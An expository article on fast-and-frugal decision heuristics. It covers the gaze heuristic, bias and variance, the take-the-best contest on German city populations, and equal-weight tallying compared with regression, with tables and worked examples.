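# Fast-and-Frugal Heuristics When Information Is Scarce

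## What a fast-and-frugal heuristic is and when information is scarce

A fast-and-frugal heuristic is a decision rule with stated steps that ignores part of the available information. It is fast because it takes little computation and frugal because it uses few facts. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied such rules since the 1990s. They argue that, under uncertainty, a person who ignores some of the information can judge more accurately than one who uses all of it, which many decision theorists at first thought impossible. Researchers now largely accept that this sometimes happens, but they disagree about how often it does and what it implies for the idea of a rational decision.

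Experiments show that baseball outfielders rely on several simple rules to catch a high ball. The simplest is the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high in the air, the player fixes his gaze on it, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This brings him to where the ball comes down without his having to calculate the landing spot, which depends on the ball's initial distance, speed and angle, as well as air resistance, wind and spin. The biologist Richard Dawkins once wrote that a player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations", but there is no evidence that brains do this, according to *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009).

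This works because the angle of gaze depends on the ratio of the ball's height to its horizontal distance from the player. If the player keeps that ratio fixed, the distance must shrink to zero as the height does. The ball must already be high because a player who kept the ratio fixed while it was still climbing would have to let the distance grow, and would back away from a ball that may be about to drop in front of him.

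Bats, birds and dragonflies keep a constant optical angle to their prey, and dogs do the same with a Frisbee, so the rule does not require conscious thought. People can also apply it deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of the pilots who landed an airliner in the Hudson River after using the rule to infer that they could not reach a runway.

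Fast-and-frugal heuristics have three parts. A search rule sets what to look up and in what order, a stopping rule sets when to stop looking, and a decision rule turns the findings into a choice or an action. For the outfielder, the search rule is to look at the angle of gaze, the stopping rule is to look for nothing else, and the decision rule is to change speed whenever the angle changes. This example fits the scheme slightly loosely, because the player stops searching for other things to watch at once but keeps watching the ball until he catches it. A house hunter fits better if she views houses one at a time, stops at the first that meets a standard she set beforehand, and buys it.

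A cue is a piece of information about an option, such as whether a city has a major-league football team. The criterion is the unknown quantity to be judged, such as the city's population.

### Where the programme came from

The house hunter's rule comes from Herbert Simon, who named it "satisficing" in the 1950s. Economists of the time assumed that decision-makers had complete information, perfect foresight and unlimited power to calculate. Simon wanted a model of behaviour suited to the information and computing capacity that real organisms have in the environments where they live. He called this bounded rationality. Limited brainpower was only half of his point. Chess has an optimal line of play, but no mind or computer can find it, so even a very powerful player needs rules of thumb. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the word "heuristic" different connotations. They ran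 experiments in which people's answers departed from logic or probability theory, and attributed the departures to mental shortcuts such as availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They granted that such shortcuts are economical and usually effective, but they designed nearly every experiment to catch an error, and many readers came away thinking of heuristics as flaws in reasoning.

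In the 1990s Gigerenzer's group returned to Simon's practice of writing each rule out step by step, so that a computer could run it. Simon's rules dealt with preferences, where no answer is correct. The group also tried rules on inferences, where the answer can be checked, so they could test accuracy. They were challenging the accuracy-effort trade-off, the assumption that a person who puts in less effort must lose accuracy, which makes heuristics at best a reasonable way to save effort. The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote that a rule which decides on the most important point alone "will rarely pass a test of reasonableness", but they did not test this. Gigerenzer's group did, and reported less-is-more effects, cases in which, beyond some point, more information or computation lowers accuracy even when it is free. (The claim is not that the least information is always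 best.) Two ideas that organise the programme came from this work. The adaptive toolbox is the collection of heuristics among which a person chooses. Ecological rationality is the view that a rule is rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it.

### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

The programme relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, a person knows all the options, all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, with roulette as the standard example. Under uncertainty, she doesn't know all of these, and she may not even be able to list what could happen.

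The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out the axioms of modern Bayesian decision theory in 1954, used the term "small world" for a situation in which the decision-maker can list every possible future state and consequence of her actions. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, uses the term to sort decisions into four kinds. A small world with known probabilities is risk. A small world with unknown probabilities is ambiguity, as with a slot machine whose bias the casino doesn't disclose. When nobody can list the states and consequences, as in launching a new product or planning a war, there is uncertainty in the full sense. Other problems are well defined but intractable, because nobody can compute the best answer. For example, a salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 61 towns has more possible routes than there are atoms in the universe.

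Savage thought it would be ridiculous to apply his theory outside small worlds, and he gave chess and planning a picnic as examples of what lay outside. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and held that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. His position has some merit, because a careful person can usually put numbers on her doubts, keep them consistent and act on them, even when planning a picnic. Gigerenzer objects that the numbers must add up to one over a complete list of possibilities, which she doesn't have under real uncertainty. Both sides can agree that a method that gives the best answer when the probabilities are known may do badly when someone has to estimate them from a short record, and most of the cases need only this weaker point.

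### Three ways to be short of information

"Scarce information" covers three conditions, and discussions of heuristics slide between them more than they should.

Information can be scarce in different ways. A person may look up few cues for a decision because time is short or the facts are hard to get. An emergency room doctor, for example, may use a rule based on records of thousands of patients but have only a minute to assess the next one. A person may also have few past observations to learn from, even if they know a lot about the present case. An investor can look up hundreds of figures on each fund today, but has only so many years of returns from which to learn which figures help predict performance. Or there may be no comparable past at all, as when someone founds a kind of business nobody has run before.

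The nine cases that follow differ in which of these conditions they face, so the argument for simple rules also differs. When a person has few cues available, a rule that needs few cues is convenient, and the old trade-off between accuracy and effort adequately explains its appeal. When past observations are few, there is a statistical reason to expect that ignoring information can raise accuracy, and the next part explains why. When no comparable past exists, that reason no longer applies, because it assumes that the past cases and the new one come from the same source. There is no sharp line between this last condition and extreme uncertainty, in which the cues themselves are missing or too weak to rely on.

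### Bias, variance and the London temperatures

The statistical reason starts from a standard result about prediction error. Imagine a true pattern in the world and a method that tries to learn it from a sample of observations. Now imagine giving the method many different samples of the same size, so that it produces many slightly different guesses at the pattern. If error counts as the square of the distance between prediction and outcome, then on average:

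Total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average of all those guesses. Here the word does not mean prejudice or an error in reasoning, the sense in which Kahneman and Tversky used it. Variance is how widely the guesses scatter around their own average from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictable error that no method can remove.

Suppose the true value is 10. One method ignores the data and always answers 7. Its bias is 3 and its variance is zero, so its mean squared error, apart from noise, is 9. Another method answers 6 for half of the samples and 14 for the other half. Its average answer is 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16, and so is its mean squared error. The method that ignores the data therefore has the lower error.

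Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with the weather. They took London's mean temperature for each day of 2000, drew random samples of 30 days, and fitted polynomials of different degrees to each sample. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, one of degree 2 has a single bend, and each further degree allows one more bend. They used least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest total squared distance to the 30 points. For each degree, they then measured how far the curve lay from the 30 days used to fit it and how far it lay from days outside the sample.

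On the 30 fitted days, the error shrank as the degree rose. This must happen because a curve of degree 5 can match the best curve of degree 4 and has one more coefficient to adjust. By degree 29, the curve could pass through all 30 points exactly. On the unseen days, the error fell until degree 4 and then rose. Low-degree curves cannot bend enough to follow the rise into summer and the fall into winter. High-degree curves can, but they also fit a chance cold snap in the sample and make spurious swings between the sampled days.

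Statisticians call this second failure overfitting. Accidents of the sample are treated as part of the pattern, so the method explains old data well but predicts new data badly. The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which means fitting the method on some cases and scoring it on others. In cross-validation, a common form, researchers might fit the method on one half of the data and test it on the other. Such tests are routine in machine learning but much less so elsewhere. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler estimated in 2000 that thousands of psychology articles rest on good fit alone. In a 2014 review of fifty years of utility models in economics, Daniel Friedman and colleagues put the models' power to predict out of sample "in the poor-to-nonexistent range".

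Nobody knows the true pattern behind London's temperatures, so the prediction error cannot be split into bias and variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore repeated the exercise for an invented town whose temperatures follow a degree-3 polynomial, again with samples of 30 noisy observations. Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 were biased because they cannot reproduce such a curve. Those of degree 3 and above had no bias, but their predictions got worse with each added degree because variance increased. Degree 2 still predicted better than degree 10, even though the degree-10 polynomials match the true curve on average.

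The London example supports heuristics less than enthusiasts sometimes suggest. A degree-4 curve did best, not the straight line. This favours moderate simplicity over either extreme. The result is also for only 30 days of observations. With ten times as many, the variance of such curves falls to roughly a tenth, while the bias of a curve that is too stiff stays the same. Simple methods therefore have this advantage only while observations are few relative to the number of things a method has to estimate, and the learning curves of a simple and a complex method can cross as the record grows. Gigerenzer and Brighton call "it avoids overfitting" a shorthand for an interaction between the rule, the environment and the sample size. Which environments favour which rules has to be settled by experiment.

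The argument has two further limits. First, the formula above applies to squared error, but many decisions are simply right or wrong. For such errors, bias and variance multiply instead of adding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so the simple sum no longer holds, although Pedro Domingos published a more general version in 2000. The second limit, which seems to me more serious, at least for a reader who comes from statistics, is that nothing in the argument is specific to heuristics.

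A Bayesian statistician who starts from a prior, an expectation stated before seeing the data, also deliberately accepts some bias to make her estimates more stable. The formula supports restraint in learning from small samples. Only comparing their performance can show whether a one-line rule or a complex method with a sensible prior is the better way to apply that restraint.

### What the "rationality wars" are about

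The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop named this dispute in 2002. Gigerenzer, who describes himself as a participant rather than an observer, identifies three parties in his own history of it. Many economists and decision theorists hold to logical rationality, which requires consistent preferences, maximal expected utility, and beliefs revised by the rules of probability. Kahneman and Tversky's school accepts that standard and documents how people fall short of it. Gigerenzer's school denies that the standard applies outside small worlds, and asks whether a way of deciding works where people use it.

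The best-known dispute concerns Linda, a fictional woman whose description suggests she is a feminist. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This violates probability theory, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer replies that "probable" has everyday meanings, such as "plausible", that make the answer sensible, and that the error largely disappears when people are asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. In Klaus Fiedler's 1988 experiment, changing the wording from probability to frequency cut the error from 77% to 27% of participants. That is a large effect, but it did not eliminate the error, and people do encounter questions in the original wording. Kahneman and Tversky defended their norms in 1996 and accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism".

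The parties also dispute whether inconsistency does any harm. With Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer searched more than 100 studies of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and found none in which anyone lost money by trading around this cycle. Gigerenzer calls the absence striking, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because few researchers had looked for such losses. Of more than a thousand articles on preference reversals, a related phenomenon, only four tested for costs.

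Samuels, Stich and Bishop thought the dispute was mostly rhetorical, with one side stressing the failures of human reasoning and the other its successes. Gigerenzer answers that the two sides disagree about what counts as good reasoning. More recently, the philosopher Alejandro Hortal, who belongs to neither camp, has tried to reconcile them. In *Rationality wars* (2025), he argues that each discipline has a concept of rationality suited to its own methods, and that both sides go wrong when they offer theirs as the definition for every purpose. Both sides have made concessions that support his view. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1973 that ease of recall is an "ecologically valid clue" to frequency, Kahneman later called consistency too demanding a standard, and Gigerenzer's school accepts logic and probability in small worlds. The school also relies on consistency more than its rhetoric admits,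 since a rule that checks cues from best to worst needs a consistent ranking of cues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Hortal's pluralism may well be the right treatment for the word "rational", but it does not affect the claim that started the debate, which does not depend on how anyone defines the word. The claim is that a person who looks at one good cue gets more answers right than a person who weighs all the cues, on cases that were not used to set up her rule. Gigerenzer's group first tested this with the populations of German cities.

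## Guessing which of two cities is larger with take-the-best

The test questions took the form "Which city has more inhabitants, Hamburg or Cologne?" A person who doesn't remember the two populations must infer the answer from other things she knows, such as which city has a football team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed a rule for such inferences called take-the-best, short for "take the best, ignore the rest". They then used a computer to compare it with several standard statistical methods.

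### The rule and one pair of cities

To use take-the-best, a person needs her cues ranked from most to least trustworthy. The ranking goes by cue validity. Take all the pairs of cities that a cue tells apart, meaning that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. Let R be the number of these pairs in which the city with the feature is the larger one, and W the number in which it is the smaller one. Then:

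Cue validity = R / (R + W)

In pairs of German cities in the early 1990s where only one had a Bundesliga team, that city was the larger one 87% of the time, so the football cue had a validity of 0.87. A cue with a validity of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Once she has the ranking, the person goes through three steps:

1. Search: look up the most valid cue for both cities.
2. Stop: if one city has the feature and the other lacks it, or she doesn't know whether the other has it, stop searching. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the next cue in the ranking.
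3. Decide: choose the city with the feature. If she runs out of cues, guess.

(If she has heard of only one of the two cities, she skips all this and picks that one.)

Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues. The table lists them in order of validity, with the share of all city pairs that each cue tells apart and its values for Dortmund and Düsseldorf.

| Cue | Validity | Pairs told apart | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
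|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 2% | no | no |
| Has been an exposition site | 0.91 | 25% | yes | yes |
| Bundesliga football team | 0.87 | 30% | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 38% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 30% | no | yes |
| One-letter licence plate code | 0.75 | 34% | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | 51% | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 30% | yes | no |
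| In the former East Germany | 0.51 | 27% | no | no |

Neither city is the national capital, so the first cue does not help the person choose, and she moves on. Both have been exposition sites, so the second cue does not help either. Dortmund has a Bundesliga team and Düsseldorf does not, so she stops there and answers Dortmund. This is correct, as Dortmund had 599,055 inhabitants and Düsseldorf 575,794. She looked up six of the eighteen facts and did not reach Düsseldorf's status as a state capital.

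Adding up all the evidence would not have helped her here. Each city has five of the nine features, so someone who counts features has to guess. Someone who weights each feature by its validity gives Düsseldorf 0.77 + 0.75 = 1.52 for the features that only it has, gives Dortmund 0.87 + 0.56 = 1.43, and wrongly picks Düsseldorf. But it is easy to find pairs on which take-the-best fails, so a fair comparison needs many pairs. Cologne and Stuttgart, for example, have the same features except that Stuttgart is a state capital, so the rule picks Stuttgart, which had about 580,000 inhabitants to Cologne's 954,000. Someone who weighs all nine features makes the same mistake, because no feature favours Cologne.

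### The 1996 contest

Gigerenzer and Goldstein used all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all 83 of the cities and knew 0, 10, 20, 50, 75 or 100% of the cue values for the cities they recognised. For each of the 504 combinations, they created 500 people who differed in which cities and facts they knew, and each of these 252,000 people guessed the larger city in all 3,403 pairs. In a pilot study of 26 Chicago undergraduates, the cities that the students recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein built the same tendency into the simulation.

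Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that would do better than take-the-best, and tested five of the suggestions. All five use every available fact, up to 20 values for each pair: nine cues for each city, plus whether the person has heard of it. They also tested two versions of take-the-best that don't need the cues to be ranked.

| Method | How it works | Correct, average | Correct, all cue values known |
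|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | First cue that tells the cities apart, in order of validity | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Weighted tallying | Adds the validities of the features each city has | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| Multiple regression | Fits weights to the populations, allowing for overlap between cues | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Tallying | Counts the features each city has | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Weighted linear model | Like weighted tallying, but subtracts for features a city lacks | 62.3% | 62.5% |
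| Unit-weight linear model | Like tallying, but subtracts for features a city lacks | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Minimalist | Like take-the-best, with cues in random order | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Take-the-last | Like take-the-best, starting with the cue that decided the previous question | 64.5% | 67.5% |

The percentages are low because they average over people who had heard of few cities or none. Four methods scored within 0.2 points of each other, which is effectively a tie. The methods differed much more in effort, since take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 values per question, while the other five methods always used every available value.

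The two linear models lost because they often favoured a city the person had never heard of over a familiar one. Most German cities lack most of the nine features, so the familiar city often scored lower. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein reran both models with the instruction to pick the familiar city first, the whole gap disappeared, so the loss had little to do with how the models weighed evidence.

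Minimalist, which tries the cues in random order, was on average only 1.1 points less accurate than take-the-best, although the gap reached about 4 points for people who knew everything. So ranking the cues helps, but a person who ranks them wrongly loses little accuracy.

In an early run, take-the-last had a misleading lead of some 10 points over every other method. The questions paired the largest city with all the others, then the next largest, and so on, so a cue that had just pointed to the larger city was likely to do so again on the next question. The lead disappeared when the questions were put in random order.

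The contest has a bigger limitation, which affects all the methods. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the nine validities, and so the ranking and the direction in which each cue points, from all 83 cities. These were the same cities that they then asked about. They handed weighted tallying the true validities as well. Regression got the actual populations of all 83 cities, including those the simulated person had never heard of. (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, describe the 1996 methods as learning from a subset of the cities, but the 1996 paper itself gives a different account.)

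The simulated people therefore lacked facts about the two cities, but they knew exactly how reliably each cue indicated the larger one. Take-the-best lost almost no accuracy by looking up fewer cues, which was enough to contradict the decision theorists who had expected a clear loss. The contest couldn't show that ignoring information protects against overfitting, because none of the methods had to predict new cases.

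### Learning the order from a few cities

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein repeated the comparison out of sample, fitting each method to a random half of the cities and testing it on pairs from the other half. When fitted to all 83 cities, regression had got 74.3% of pairs right and take-the-best 74.2%. On the new cities take-the-best got 72.2%, regression 71.9% and tallying 71.4%. Take-the-best moved ahead of regression, as expected from the argument about overfitting, but the difference is about one question in 300.

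Chater and colleagues wanted stronger competitors for take-the-best than regression, which assumes that cues simply add up. They chose four general-purpose methods from psychology and artificial intelligence. Nearest neighbour finds the past pair most similar to the present one and copies its answer. The generalized context model, which psychologists use to explain how people categorize things, uses all past pairs and gives similar ones more weight. The other two were a small neural network with two hidden units and C4.5, a program that builds a tree of questions from the data. All four can learn that what a cue means depends on whether another cue is present.

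Chater and colleagues wrote each pair in both orders (Dortmund and Düsseldorf, then Düsseldorf and Dortmund), which gives 6,806 comparisons. They trained each method on some percentage of these and tested it on all 6,806. Every simulated person knew all the cities and all their cue values, so only past experience was scarce. Take-the-best did better than its rivals when the training set was small. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, it led or tied with up to about 40% of the objects as training data, after which the other methods overtook it. The gaps were small throughout. Chater and colleagues concluded that guessing city sizes is a poor way to tell such methods apart, and that there is no special reason to think people use take-the-best.

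Their test was flawed, though, because it covered all the comparisons, including those used for training. If the 40% refers to comparisons, about 64% of the city pairs in the test had already appeared in training, in one order or the other. This figure is rough because Chater and colleagues refer to comparisons in their text but to cities in a caption. The overlap helps methods that memorise past answers, and it helps them more with larger training sets, where take-the-best appeared to fall behind.

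Henry Brighton reran the contest in 2006 with cross-validation, so the test no longer included cities used for training. Take-the-best then beat every rival at every sample size. His result is the better guide to how the methods perform on new cities.

That result depends on which methods take-the-best is compared with. Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin reported in 1999 that two other methods beat it on the city task when data were scarce: PROBEX, a model that works from remembered examples, and ridge regression, ordinary regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Gigerenzer and Brighton do not list ridge regression among the methods compared in the reanalysis. So Brighton's finding supports take-the-best over flexible methods that lack such a restraint, but leaves open whether it beats methods that have one.

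### Why a cleverer order does worse

Take-the-best ranks cues by their validity over all pairs, which is a defect because a person consults each cue only on pairs that the higher-ranked cues have left undecided. Suppose cues A, B and C have validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, and B largely duplicates A. On the pairs that A leaves undecided, B might be right only 60% of the time while C is still right 75% of the time, so C should come second.

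Ranking by conditional validity corrects this. After choosing the first cue, the person sets aside every pair that cue decides, recalculates the validity of the other cues on the remaining pairs, chooses the best of them, and repeats the process. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that this version fits known data better than take-the-best does. However, Gigerenzer and Brighton report that its accuracy on new cities drops to the level of the neural network and the other complex methods.

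This is the most useful result in the dispute because it shows where the advantage comes from. Both versions stop at a single cue and decide by it, so stopping early can't be what makes take-the-best more accurate than its rivals. The two differ only in whether they take account of the dependencies between cues. Doing so requires estimating each later validity from an ever smaller set of pairs that earlier cues left undecided, and those estimates vary a lot from one sample to the next. In the error formula, this reduces bias a little but increases variance.

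If this is right, a method that uses every cue but ignores the dependencies between them should also do well. Naive Bayes is such a method. It treats the cues as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies their probabilities. According to Chater and colleagues, take-the-best performed nearly as well as naive Bayes in tests at Gigerenzer's own laboratory. That is a good result for a rule that bases its decision on one cue, but it suggests that one-reason decisions are only one of several ways to get the benefit of ignoring dependencies.

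Ignoring dependencies can also be a mistake. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two versions in two invented environments in which they knew the true pattern. Take-the-best won in the one where all the cues were highly correlated with the criterion and differed mainly in how many pairs they told apart. It lost in the other, where the cues were unrelated to each other and each mattered more than all the later ones combined. Variance was again the reason it lost, even though theorists had proved that take-the-best is unbiased in that environment.

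### How few examples mislead

A learner with few examples can put the cues in the wrong order, or she can get the direction of a cue wrong and believe, say, that cities with a football team tend to be smaller. The second mistake is worse, because every decision she makes with that cue is then more likely to be wrong than right.

Its frequency is easy to calculate if one assumes that the pairs she sees are independent. Take a weak cue with a true validity of 0.6. She sees five pairs that the cue tells apart and goes with the majority. She learns the cue backwards if it points the right way in two or fewer of the five:

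0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 0.32

So she has the direction wrong 32% of the time. She gets 60% of later pairs right when she has the direction right and 40% when she has it backwards, which averages to 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.4, or about 54%, hardly better than guessing. After 25 pairs she still has the direction wrong 15% of the time, and she needs about 65 pairs to bring that down to 5%.

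With a cue of validity 0.9, five pairs mislead her less than 1% of the time, and three pairs less than 5% of the time. She needs more pairs when the cue is weaker.

Compared with knowing a cue's direction for certain, having to learn it lowers expected accuracy by the chance of learning it backwards multiplied by (2v − 1), where v is the cue's validity. This loss is small for very weak cues, which add little accuracy even when used correctly, and for very strong cues, which a learner rarely gets backwards. With five pairs, the loss is greatest at a validity of about 0.65, where it is seven percentage points. Cues of about this validity are common, and a person with little experience should be most careful with them.

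Real pairs are less informative than the calculation assumes. Five cities make ten pairs, but each city appears in four of them, so one unusual city can distort the whole sample. Some cues also rarely discriminate between cities. The national capital cue is never wrong, but someone who learns from ten of the 83 cities has only a 12% chance of having Berlin in her sample. Without Berlin, she has no pair that could show her how accurate the cue is.

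Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, measured how often this happens. They used 19 data sets, the German cities and 18 others, and let each method learn from two to ten objects. The learned direction of a cue was right about 60% of the time with two objects, over 70% with six and 80% with ten. The accuracy of take-the-best depended little on how closely the learned cue order matched the true one (correlations no higher than 0.2) and much more on how many cues had the right direction (correlations between 0.6 and 0.7 for two objects). This fits the 1996 result that shuffling the cues lowers accuracy only a little. It also means that much of what a beginner needs to know is whether a feature counts for or against an option.

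### Could anyone work out the order?

Critics have questioned whether take-the-best is as simple as it looks. Looking up six facts takes little effort, but someone has to rank the cues beforehand. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson pointed out in 2002 that ranking nine cues on 83 cities takes 30,627 checks, one for each cue on each of the 3,403 pairs. In 2008, Michael Dougherty, Ana Franco-Watkins and Rick Thomas extended this criticism in *Psychological Review*, arguing that the heuristic's apparent simplicity depends on complex preparation. They concluded that it fails as a model of the mind because people could not plausibly keep track of such records and compute validities from them.

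Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Goldstein replied in the same journal that people can get the order of the cues from other individuals, their culture or evolution, much as a medical student learns which symptom to check first without going through the patient records herself. This answers the objection that nobody could do the calculations. It also changes what the theory claims, because the rule's accuracy then depends on the quality of the advice, and in an unfamiliar field there may be no advice.

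Katsikopoulos and colleagues instead argued that a person can skip most of the calculations. Their version of take-the-best used the exact values of numerical cues, whereas the 1996 version used only yes-or-no values. After learning from seven objects, which form only 21 pairs, it got 74% of new pairs right on average, compared with 76% after learning from half of each data set.

The researchers also tested whether people know a cue's direction, meaning whether a higher value goes with more or less of the thing being judged, without seeing any data. They asked 50 students in Berlin about 51 cues from ten of the data sets, for example whether a city with higher unemployment tends to have more homeless people. The students were right 67% of the time. The researchers then ran take-the-best with each student's cue directions and cue order. In seven of the data sets, the average accuracy was 65%,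 close to the 68% for the same rule after it had learned from half of the objects. In the other three (how long mammals sleep, accidents on stretches of highway, and fuel use in American states), it was 42%. Many students assumed, for instance, that roads with lower speed limits have fewer accidents, but in these data they have more.

Accuracy below 50%, which is worse than tossing a coin, is to be expected from the calculation about backwards cues. Common sense can replace a record of past cases as long as the world behaves as people imagine, but the students had no way of telling the three misleading data sets from the other seven.

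### Whether people search this way

Even if take-the-best is accurate, people may not use it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Chater and colleagues doubt that its frugality counts in its favour as a psychological theory. The number of facts a person looks up is a good measure of speed only if she retrieves them one at a time. If the brain retrieves many facts at once, as it seems to when people understand speech or coordinate their movements, combining all of them could be as quick as finding the best one.

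Most of the experiments present the cues on a screen or sell them, which forces people to search in sequence and so favours the heuristic. In 1999, Jörg Rieskamp and Hoffrage asked participants to pick the most profitable of four companies by clicking open one piece of information at a time. People opened only part of the table, and they tended to compare all the companies on one cue before moving to the next. This behaviour is consistent with take-the-best, but also with several other strategies.

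In 2000, Arndt Bröder ran a stricter test, using questions in which the less valid cues sometimes agreed with the best cue and sometimes contradicted it. Someone who uses take-the-best never looks at the less valid cues, so they should not affect her answers. They clearly affected the answers of the participants as a group. But when Bröder analysed participants individually, 28% in one study and 53% in another behaved roughly as if they used take-the-best or a similar rule.

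Ben Newell and David Shanks made participants pay for each cue before choosing between two shares. Under take-the-best, a person buys cues until one distinguishes the shares, then stops. Few participants followed this rule closely. Most kept buying well after finding such a cue, while a few bought too few cues and guessed.

Experience may explain some of the variation. In 2009, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked burglars, police officers and graduate students which of two houses was more likely to be burgled. Take-the-best better described the choices of the burglars and police officers, while a strategy that weighs all the cues better described those of the students. Thorsten Pachur and Gianmarco Marinello found the same split in 2013 between airport customs officers, who had to choose which passengers to search, and novices. These results contradict the older view that beginners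 take shortcuts and experts consider everything. They fit the calculation above, because a person who has seen thousands of cases has had the chance to learn which cue should come first, while a novice who relies on one cue may well have picked a bad one.

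## Simple rules against regression on twenty and more data sets

A rule that does well on the German cities may do badly on house prices or school dropout rates, so Gigerenzer's group ran the contest on twenty data sets. They compared the simple rules mainly with multiple regression, the standard tool of the social sciences. Regression multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the products, choosing the weights that minimize the squared errors on the known cases.

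The group also entered tallying. A person who uses tallying looks up every cue for both options, counts how many favour each, and chooses the option with the higher count, or guesses if the counts are equal. Unlike someone using take-the-best, she does not rank the cues, so she only needs to know the direction of each cue beforehand. To predict which of two high schools has the higher dropout rate, for example, she needs to know that low writing scores and a large share of low-income students both go with higher dropout rates, but not which matters more.

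### Why equal weights do so well

In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported that a linear formula with equal weights, or even random weights of the right sign, predicts almost as accurately as regression and sometimes more accurately. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, distinguished colleagues told Dawes at conferences that this was "impossible", and a journal at first rejected the paper as "premature".

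Using the wrong weights does little harm to a formula's predictions as long as the signs are right. Suppose that two cues vary equally widely and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and that the best weights for them are 2 and 1. Scores with equal weights then have a correlation of 0.98 with scores that use the best weights, so the two formulas put most pairs in the same order. If the cues are uncorrelated, the correlation between the scores is still 0.95.

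A researcher who uses regression has to estimate the best weights. As a rule of thumb, estimating k weights from n cases adds k/n of the noise variance to the squared error on new cases. Let R² be the share of the variation in the criterion that the best weights explain. If R² is 0.5 and there are ten cases per cue, estimation error takes away a tenth of the unexplained half, so the regression explains about 0.45 of the variation in new cases. Equal weights explain 0.98² × 0.5, or about 0.48. The table repeats the calculation for other environments.

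| Environment (weights 2 and 1) | Share explained in new cases, regression | Share explained, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| R² = 0.5, ten cases per cue, cues correlated at 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| R² = 0.5, ten cases per cue, cues uncorrelated | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| R² = 0.5, forty cases per cue, cues correlated at 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| R² = 0.9, ten cases per cue, cues correlated at 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

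Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had identified the same conditions by 1975. They found that tallying succeeded when R² was 0.5 or less, when there were ten or fewer objects per cue, and when the cues were correlated. Gigerenzer and Brighton remark that such conditions are not rare in natural environments. They are common in the social sciences, where samples are often small and outcomes hard to predict.

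### The twenty data sets

Dawes and Corrigan tested regression, but not tallying, on new cases. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this flaw in 1999, in the study that also produced the out-of-sample results for the German cities. Their twenty data sets covered biology, economics, sociology and psychology, and ten of them came from a textbook on applied regression. Each question was again a comparison of two objects, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They again fitted each method to one half of the objects and tested it on the other, with 1,000 random splits for each data set.

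| Method | Cues looked up | Correct, known cases | Correct, new cases | Correct, new cases, exact cue values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% | 76% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% | not tested |

Regression was best on the cases it had been fitted to but worst on new ones. Take-the-best beat it by three percentage points on new cases while looking up less than a third of the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking experienced decision theorists beforehand how take-the-best would do. The theorists consistently expected it to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and none guessed that it would win.

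The last column of the table weakens this result considerably. In the main contest, Czerlinski and colleagues turned every numerical cue into a yes-or-no cue by splitting it at the median, so a school with a slightly above-average writing score looked the same as the best school in the city. This handicapped regression, which can use the size of a difference. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the two methods tied at 76% when both could use the exact values. It is still remarkable that one cue does as well as a weighted sum of all of them. On the yes-or-no cues, naive Bayes beat take-the-best with 73%.

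The outcome also depends on how many cases a method can learn from. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed the house-price data from the same collection. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

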